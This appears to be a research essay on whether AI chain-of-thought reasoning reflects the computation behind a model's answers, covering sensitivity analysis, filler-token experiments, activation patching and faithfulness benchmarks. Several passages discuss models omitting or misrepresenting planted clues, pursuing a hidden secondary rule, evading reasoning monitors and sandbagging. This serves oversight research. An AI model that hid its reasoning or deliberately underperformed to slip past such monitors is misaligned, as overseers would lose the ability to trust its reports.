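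Nobody seems to have published a Γ for reasoning traces. The nearest example is *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), which computes E-values for cues that language models use when they compare two entities. The order of the entities had an E-value of 3.28 for Qwen3-1.7B, while popularity and co-occurrence had values of roughly 1.1 to 1.6. However, an experimenter can randomise the order, which makes an E-value for it unnecessary.

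### Is 2.6 large?

Some pairs of runs will have a very large hidden bias. For example, if the unseen text in one run ends with "I should check this", that run will almost certainly include the check, so a limit of 2.6 on the bias in every pair is unrealistic.

Hasegawa and Small (2017) proved in *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* that for yes-or-no outcomes, only the average has to stay within the limit. Here, that is the average over all 100 pairs of the chance that the correct run has the check, assuming the check does nothing. The result remains significant if this average is below 72%, which corresponds to a Γ of 2.6. Unseen reasoning could completely determine 44% of the pairs if the rest were even, since $0.44 + 0.56/2 = 0.72$.

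Hasegawa and Small also show how to judge a Γ using outside data. A study of drivers in Toronto compared each driver's cellphone use just before a crash with the same driver's use in an earlier period. In the most demanding comparison, the link between phone use and crashes lost significance at a Γ of 2.4. Some people might not have been driving in the earlier period and might have used a landline then. A survey suggested that 65% had been driving. They assumed complete bias for the other 35% and none for the 65%, which gives an average chance of $0.35 + 0.65/2 = 0.675$ and a Γ of 2.1. This is slightly below 2.4, so that bias alone would not make the link lose significance.

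Researchers could make a similar measurement on open models, whose full reasoning is visible:

1. Pair runs on the same question, as in the commercial log, and cut both before the checking step would usually appear.
2. Sample perhaps 100 continuations from each cut and count how many include the check. If the shares are 60% and 30%, the odds ratio is $1.5/0.43 = 3.5$.
3. Among continuations without the check, count how many are right. If the shares are 70% and 40%, this odds ratio is also 3.5.
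4. Combine the two links with the formula from the smoking section, $(3.5 \times 3.5 + 1)/(3.5+3.5) \approx 1.9$. Convert this to a probability, repeat for many pairs, and average.

Using only the 3.5 from step 2 would mean assuming that the unseen reasoning predicts the right answer perfectly. Bogdan and colleagues estimate how much one sentence changes the chance that a later one appears, but they report the difference between the two probabilities. Calculating Γ requires both probabilities, because the same difference can correspond to different odds ratios. A 30-point rise multiplies the odds by 3.5 if it starts at 30% and by 6 if it starts at 60%.

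This procedure misses bias that arises between the cut and the check. A simpler test catches it by taking steps that have almost no effect when resampled from their own prefix, hiding the raw text, and analysing the steps as if they came from a commercial log. Any uneven split beyond chance must come from hidden bias.

One published result suggests how large that bias can be. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. Runs containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had a tiny effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision. Given an overall rejection rate of about 54%, if only one run in a pair had the sentence and only one ended in rejection, the odds that the rejection came from the run with the sentence would be at least 85 to 1. So a Γ of 2.6 would not be reassuring for a sentence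 this close to the answer.

An earlier checking step probably has much less hidden bias, but a Γ of 2.6 could still be too low. In the geometry solution, the step about point A multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 14. An equally powerful step in unseen reasoning would only have to triple the odds of the later check to reach 2.6. Such large jumps are uncommon. Du and colleagues found that only about 2% of steps changed the success rate by clearly more than 10 points in their smallest model without thinking mode. On the hardest competition problems, though, almost every response contained at least one such step. I would therefore not trust a Γ of 2.6 on hard mathematics without a measurement.

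Reading reasoning steps is a poor substitute for measuring their importance. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps, even the best model scored only about one-ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Training improved scores substantially on incorrect responses but much less on correct ones.

A measurement on open models may not apply to a commercial one either. Even within Qwen3-1.7B, steps that changed the outcome were much less common with thinking mode on. When reasoning is summarised, whether a check appears could also depend on its result, because the summariser may keep a check that found an error and drop one that found nothing. The measurement on open models should therefore use summaries of their reasoning too.

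### Unmatched prefixes and compound steps

*Reconciling Overt Bias and Hidden Bias in Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) divides the bias left after matching into *overt* bias, from measured factors that were matched only approximately, and *hidden* bias, from unmeasured ones. Two runs on the same question match exactly on difficulty but not on their earlier reasoning. With an open model, researchers can see this difference and remove it by resampling from a single prefix. In a commercial log the difference is hidden, so Γ must be large enough to account for all of it.

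Closer matching can change a result considerably. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, replacing steps flagged as possible hidden computation left accuracy 16.1 points higher than replacing text at random positions, but only 4.6 points higher than replacing a matched step two positions away.

Like an E-value, Γ can't show which part of a step mattered. If the check in the invented log usually restates the answer, the 80 to 20 split may come from the restated answer rather than the checking, but the threshold would still be 2.6. Resampling has the same limitation even though its Γ is 1. The step about point A expressed doubt and named a possible error. An earlier step that expressed doubt without naming point A had no effect, so the later step's effect may have come from naming the error. To test this, researchers could resample from the prefix of the later step and compare continuations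 that express doubt with and without naming point A.

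## Measuring computation that is not written down

E-values, Γ and ρ* all measure how strong hidden computation would have to be to overturn a result. To judge whether a model's hidden computation could be that strong, researchers have to measure it. The simplest first step is to stop the model from writing any reasoning and count how many questions it still gets right.

### Answers without a chain of thought

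*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports this measurement for 13 models on two tasks, multiplying two four-digit numbers and evaluating an arithmetic expression with five to seven nested operations. The researchers turned reasoning off and, where the provider allowed it, started each reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to continue with a number. In a second condition, they put the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer as filler.

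These are the accuracies for eight of the models. An asterisk marks models whose providers don't let users start the reply.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | With filler | Multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
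| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

How much a model can do without written reasoning varies by task, so a single number can't describe it. Qwen3.5-397B got nearly every multiplication right but fewer than a fifth of the nested expressions. The figures also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.2 solved 23% of the nested expressions and GPT-5.5 solved almost all of them, so a truncation test on these problems might show strong reliance on written reasoning for the older model and none for the newer one.

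The asterisked results need more caution because the researchers couldn't force those models to begin with an answer. They warn that this may have affected which replies they could score. The effect looks severe for Opus 4.6. The margin of error printed beside most scores matches one standard error for 1,000 problems. By the same calculation, the margins for Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic correspond to about 400 scored answers without filler and about 80 with it. If the other 920 problems went unscored, its accuracy with filler could be anywhere between 7% and 99%, using the worst-case bounds from the section on scoring only correct answers. The 30-point gain is therefore much weaker evidence than the 11-point gain for Opus 4.5.

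A model may also have memorised an answer, so getting it right doesn't show that the model worked anything out. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by training models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on invented facts and then asking questions that require combining two facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was invented and the other real. A model's ability to combine facts without written reasoning may therefore depend on how it learned them, and a benchmark that uses only one kind of fact can overestimate or underestimate that ability for the other kind.

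### Filler adds positions but not steps

When Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with filler dots in 2023, accuracy didn't improve. Ryan Greenblatt later found that filler improved results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and recent Claude Opus models, and *Reading Between the Dots* extends the finding to open models. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

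Question-only accuracy is therefore not an upper limit on what a model can do without using the content of its reasoning. Suppose DeepSeek V3 solved every one of these systems with written reasoning. Judging by question-only accuracy, 69% of its answers would appear to need the text, but the extra positions to compute at could account for 30 of those 69 percentage points.

A net gain can also understate how many answers filler changes. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, counting filler changed its answer from wrong to right on 135 of the 1,500 questions. *Reading Between the Dots* gives a p-value of about 0.0005 for the comparison, which implies that somewhat more than 80 answers changed from right to wrong. The net gain was only three or four percentage points, but filler changed whether the answer was correct on about 14%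 of the questions.

On the tasks in *Reading Between the Dots*, filler helped only when it came after the question, which suggests that the network uses the extra positions to work on the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, however, Qwen3-235B's gain on multiplication without solved examples persisted even when its filler positions couldn't read anything before them. Those positions couldn't have been computing anything specific to the question. They may have changed how the model distributed its attention, so a gain from filler can overstate hidden computation.

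Filler can also help a model pursue a second goal. In another experiment, a system prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. It did so for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the multiplications it answered was no lower with filler. Nothing in the filler showed that the model was checking for odd numbers. The check is very easy, though, because a product is odd only when both factors end in an odd digit. On two harder rules, which depended on remainders after division by 3 and by 7, filler made no significant difference for Opus 4.5.

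The transformer's structure is a reason to expect hidden computation to stay limited in this way. Its later layers can pass information back to its earlier ones only through a written token, and filler tokens fixed in advance can't carry a result. If layer 60 computes a value at one dot, layer 61 can read it at the next dot, but layer 1 can't. More dots therefore let the network do more calculations in parallel, but they don't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps.

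Evidence from inside DeepSeek V3 is consistent with this. The *logit lens* treats the network's state at an intermediate layer as if it were the final state, and shows which token the network would then predict. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared at the filler positions in the same order from earlier to later layers as when the model answered immediately. When the model wrote its reasoning out, each value appeared just before the point where it was written. Filler seems to spread one pass through the network over more positions, rather than let the model silently carry out the reasoning it would otherwise write.

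Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It believes the model gets limited benefit from filler and the reasoning involved must be "almost strictly parallel". With a chain of thought, the model could solve much harder mathematics problems, as measured by *time horizon*, which is based on how long tasks take people. The published version omits the figures, so nobody outside Anthropic can use them to set a sensitivity parameter.

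### When the behaviour needs the text

According to the necessity argument, hidden computation should matter less for behaviour that requires long calculations if those calculations have to pass through the text. *Reading Between the Dots* describes Emmons and colleagues as arguing that models struggle to evade monitors without significant help when a task requires a chain of thought.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tested the argument with planted clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The design removes most of the usual doubt about whether a model used a clue:

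1. The researchers chose mathematics problems with whole-number answers that the model had got wrong in ten out of ten attempts, so it could hardly guess them.
2. They added one of 131 clues to each prompt. Some stated the answer outright, while others had to be worked out. In one, a note attached to a code change gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin.
3. They asked the model for each clue's answer with no reasoning allowed, using 100 variations of the clue. The average probability it gave the right answer is its *no-CoT credence* in the clue.
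4. If the model then solved the original problem, it had presumably used the clue. A judge, OpenAI's o3, checked whether the reasoning showed this.

The researchers classed a clue as trivial if the credence was at least 99% and as requiring a chain of thought if it was at most 1%. In 21,272 runs with clues classed as requiring a chain of thought, they found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

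That is strong evidence, but it relies on a generous definition of "faithful". A chain of thought passed if it contained every major step in working out the clue, even if it misrepresented where the clue came from. One of METR's invented examples counts as faithful even though the model writes that it saw the calculation in a dream. Under a stricter definition, which required the model to acknowledge the clue, models often failed even on complex clues. The generous definition may be enough for an overseer who wants to notice that something odd is going on, but it isn't enough for someone who needs an accurate account of the cause.

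The professor and metadata hints used in many faithfulness tests were trivial for all the models METR tested. Models have the least need to write about hints like these, so the fact that they often leave them out doesn't tell us much about clues that take work to use.

A detector given the problem and the written reasoning, but not the clue, flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 3.8% of those that didn't. It also flagged about 99% of the runs that used trivial clues, so the text remained useful even in those cases. But if only one run in 1,000 used a clue, only about one in 40 of the runs flagged at these rates would have used one.

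The runs also differed from ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so the researchers wrote a prompt, which they call rather unnatural, to make models use them. Such a prompt could also make models mention clues more often. The results held up under modest attempts to make the models hide their reasoning.

The thyroid cases, in which Qwen3-8B needed its chain of thought but almost never mentioned the patient's sex, don't contradict this. There, the diagnosis as a whole required written work, whereas in METR's experiment the clue itself did. The necessity argument therefore applies only if the particular consideration an overseer is looking for requires written work, and low question-only accuracy on the whole task doesn't establish that.

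Anthropic claims that if a model's reasoning leaves out some piece of information, the model probably isn't benefiting from long written reasoning about it. Anthropic adds that it has not broadly assessed which tasks in its risk scenarios models can do without extended reasoning, and that some tasks, such as subtly underperforming on purpose, may not need many steps.

### Question-only accuracy as a benchmark

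VanderWeele and Ding suggested judging an unmeasured confounder by comparing it with the measured ones. For pooled logs of a model's runs, the model's accuracy when given only the question is a natural measured confounder, because a model that can answer a question unaided may both write differently about it and get it right more often.

In an invented log of 200 runs, the model wrote a checking step in 100. The researcher asks each question again many times without allowing written reasoning, and labels the question "answerable" if the model is right at least half the time.

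| | Answerable unaided | Not answerable unaided | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a check | 54 of 60 right | 18 of 40 right | 72 of 100 right |
| Without a check | 18 of 30 right | 21 of 70 right | 39 of 100 right |

1. Runs with a check are right $72/39 = 1.85$ times as often, which gives an E-value of 3.1. On its own, this number is hard to judge.
2. Answerable questions are twice as common among the runs with a check (60% against 30%). They also double the chance of a right answer, from 45% to 90% with a check and from 30% to 60% without one. Both links are therefore 2.
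3. The bounding factor is $2 \times 2/(2+2-1) = 1.33$, so a confounder with these links would leave a ratio of at least $1.85/1.33 = 1.38$.
4. Because the researcher has measured this confounder, there is no need to settle for a bound. Within each column, runs with a check are right exactly 1.5 times as often.
5. The E-value for 1.5 is 2.4. Any *other* hidden factor would need links of 2.4 with both the check and the answer, which is stronger than unaided ability itself.

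The same comparison works for ρ. In the linear model, the log has a breakdown point of 0.33, while unaided ability produces a correlation of only about 0.12 between the unexplained parts of the check and the answer. A researcher could reasonably conclude that easy questions alone don't explain the association. If the links in step 2 had been 4 instead of 2, the bounding factor would have been 2.3, and the researcher could not have safely drawn that conclusion without the adjustment.

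Question-only accuracy is a single number for each question, so it can't account for differences between runs on the same question or help choose a Γ for pairs of such runs. For these pairs, one can instead cut both runs before the checking step and measure how often the model is already right when forced to answer, although this misses any plan the model hasn't yet carried out.

The measurement may also understate what the model can do. Ten solved examples, filler or special training might bring out more unaided ability than an instruction to answer immediately, and the right comparison is with the ability available during an ordinary run, which has plenty of extra positions. Running the test both with and without filler and using the higher figure for each question would be cautious. On multiple-choice questions, guessing can make the measurement overstate ability. With four options, a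 model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, which is why METR used problems with whole-number answers.

### Being able to answer is not the same as answering that way

The most serious limitation of question-only accuracy is that it measures how well a model can answer without written reasoning, while an auditor wants to know whether the model relied on the reasoning it wrote. A model that is right 90% of the time without its text might produce nearly all of its ordinary answers without relying on that text, or none of them.

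The ten arithmetic problems from the section on planted hints show how far the two can come apart, since the model could solve them unaided but followed the wrong reasoning it was given every time. (The text was someone else's choice, of course, and the model might treat reasoning it has just written differently.)

High question-only accuracy means that hidden computation could play a large role, but doesn't establish that it does. Low question-only accuracy is more informative because it limits how often the model could have reached right answers without the written reasoning. Given the filler results, that limit should be based on accuracy measured with extra positions.

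### Exchanging internal activations

To find out which route a model used, researchers can change the network's internal states directly. They run the model on two prompts, copy some of the activations from the first run into the second, and see whether the second answer moves towards the first.

*Reading Between the Dots* describes this experiment for filler. DeepSeek V3 had to add a number to a fact, such as 93 to the age at which Mozart died. The researchers made 500 pairs of questions with the same number but different facts, and copied the stored results at the filler positions from the first question to the second. Both questions had the same dots, so the copying didn't change the text. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers. The model gave that answer in 13% of pairs.

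The dots therefore carried information about a particular fact, and the model used it. Question-only accuracy can't establish this. It is unclear whether 13% is a large share, because the model could still read the second question directly in the prompt, and that information conflicted with the copied activations. The 13% measures how often the copied activations overrode the prompt, not how often the model depends on its filler positions when nothing conflicts with them.

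The result also depends on what the researcher counts. On the systems of equations, the same kind of exchange changed the model's answer in 35% of pairs but produced the other question's answer in only 6%, so most of the changes were corruptions. The 35% includes any disruption the exchange caused, while the 6% misses cases where the model used the copied value and then made a mistake.

Where the researcher intervenes matters even more. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, a filler list of animals helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code much more than a list of Fibonacci numbers did. Copying activations from the animal run into the Fibonacci run recovered over 90% of the difference in roughly the first 30 layers, but in layers 70 and above it made accuracy worse than in the unmodified Fibonacci run. Copying at any single position tested wasn't enough.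 Someone who tried only late layers or single positions would have concluded that the filler activations contributed nothing.

If the probability of the answer hardly falls when researchers replace the activations at the reasoning tokens, as in *Bypassing the Rationale*, the model may have bypassed its text, or it may have used the text but also been able to reach the answer without it. Truncating the text has the same redundancy problem, and intervening on activations instead doesn't solve it. The result also depends on the choice of intervention. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's comparison, the estimated effect of the same step differed by 11 points between rewriting its text and patching its activations.

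A sensitivity parameter taken from an activation exchange should therefore be reported as a range across layers, positions and outcome measures, because a single figure would partly reflect the experimenter's choice of intervention.

Reading activations without changing them is less disruptive. The pipeline in *Reading Between the Dots* applies the logit lens at every filler position, subtracts the average over all examples, and gives the top 50 tokens to a language model to interpret. It recovered the hidden intermediate values in 82–94% of examples. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts wrongly, both facts were usually readable in the activations but their sum wasn't. But a value can be readable without the network using it, so decoding works best alongside an exchange of activations. In this case, copying only the positions where a fact was readable produced most of the effect, and copying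 the other positions produced almost none.

These methods need access to a model's weights. The tasks also had intermediate values that the researchers could specify in advance, such as the sum of 35 and 93, and deciding whether to deceive someone doesn't involve comparable values.

### Checking the tests against labels

Another way to judge how badly hidden computation distorts reliance tests is to run them on chains of thought already labelled faithful or unfaithful. Such labels are hard to get. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) states that there is "no gold metric" for faithfulness when the model's underlying reasoning is unknown.

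Angdembay and colleagues used the human labels in FaithCoT-Bench to check a step-removal score, which is the average change in the answer's probability when one step is deleted. They report an *AUROC*, the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen faithful chain as more faithful than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. Step removal had an AUROC of 0.349 on 633 chains (95% interval 0.305 to 0.389), so it scored the unfaithful chain as more faithful about two times in three.

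When the answer was correct, deleting a step changed its probability by an average of 0.23 for faithful chains and 0.41 for unfaithful ones. This may be because a model that has solved a problem can often solve it again without one of the steps, while a model that has written a justification for an answer it couldn't otherwise reach may lose the answer when part of the justification is deleted. The AUROC was 0.333 among correct answers and 0.470 among wrong answers, which is indistinguishable from guessing in the second case.

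This result is a serious problem for step removal as a measure of faithfulness, but much less of a problem for it as a measure of reliance. The first group of chains may well have been accurate accounts that the model didn't need, in which case a low reliance score would be correct. Angdembay and colleagues similarly describe the score as tracking how closely the answer is coupled to the reasoning.

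The human labels are also imperfect, because annotators can't see the computation either and may have judged reasoning more harshly when it led to a wrong answer. Labeling every chain with a wrong answer unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.696, higher than any of the automatic scores. Only a language model judge did better, with 0.771 on the same chains.

Angdembay and colleagues also built a set of chains from hint experiments to avoid relying on annotators. They took problems that a model first got wrong but then got right after a hint, without mentioning the hint in its reasoning, and compared them with problems it had solved without help. Step removal again did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen-2.5-7B. They also cite a concurrent study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026), which built chains with a known ground truth and found that some tests based on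 altering the text did worse than chance.

The hint labels are uncertain, because the model solved 59% of the same problems on a single new attempt without the hint. It might therefore have found the answer anyway in many of the runs labelled as hint-driven. The same uncertainty is why a monitor's causal recall can't be reported as a single number. The comparison also favours the inverted result, because the unhinted chains all came from problems the model could solve, where deleting a step was likely to matter less.

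Among wrong answers, where none of the automatic text-based scores was detectably better than guessing, a simple classifier trained on Llama's activations separated faithful from unfaithful chains with an AUROC of 0.67. For Qwen it reached only 0.55, which was not significant. For correct answers, the result was significant for Qwen but not for Llama. Classifiers trained on correct answers did not work on wrong ones, and those trained on wrong answers did not work on correct ones. A calibration of hidden computation on one open model may therefore fail on another of similar size, and a calibration on a model's correct answers may fail on its wrong ones.
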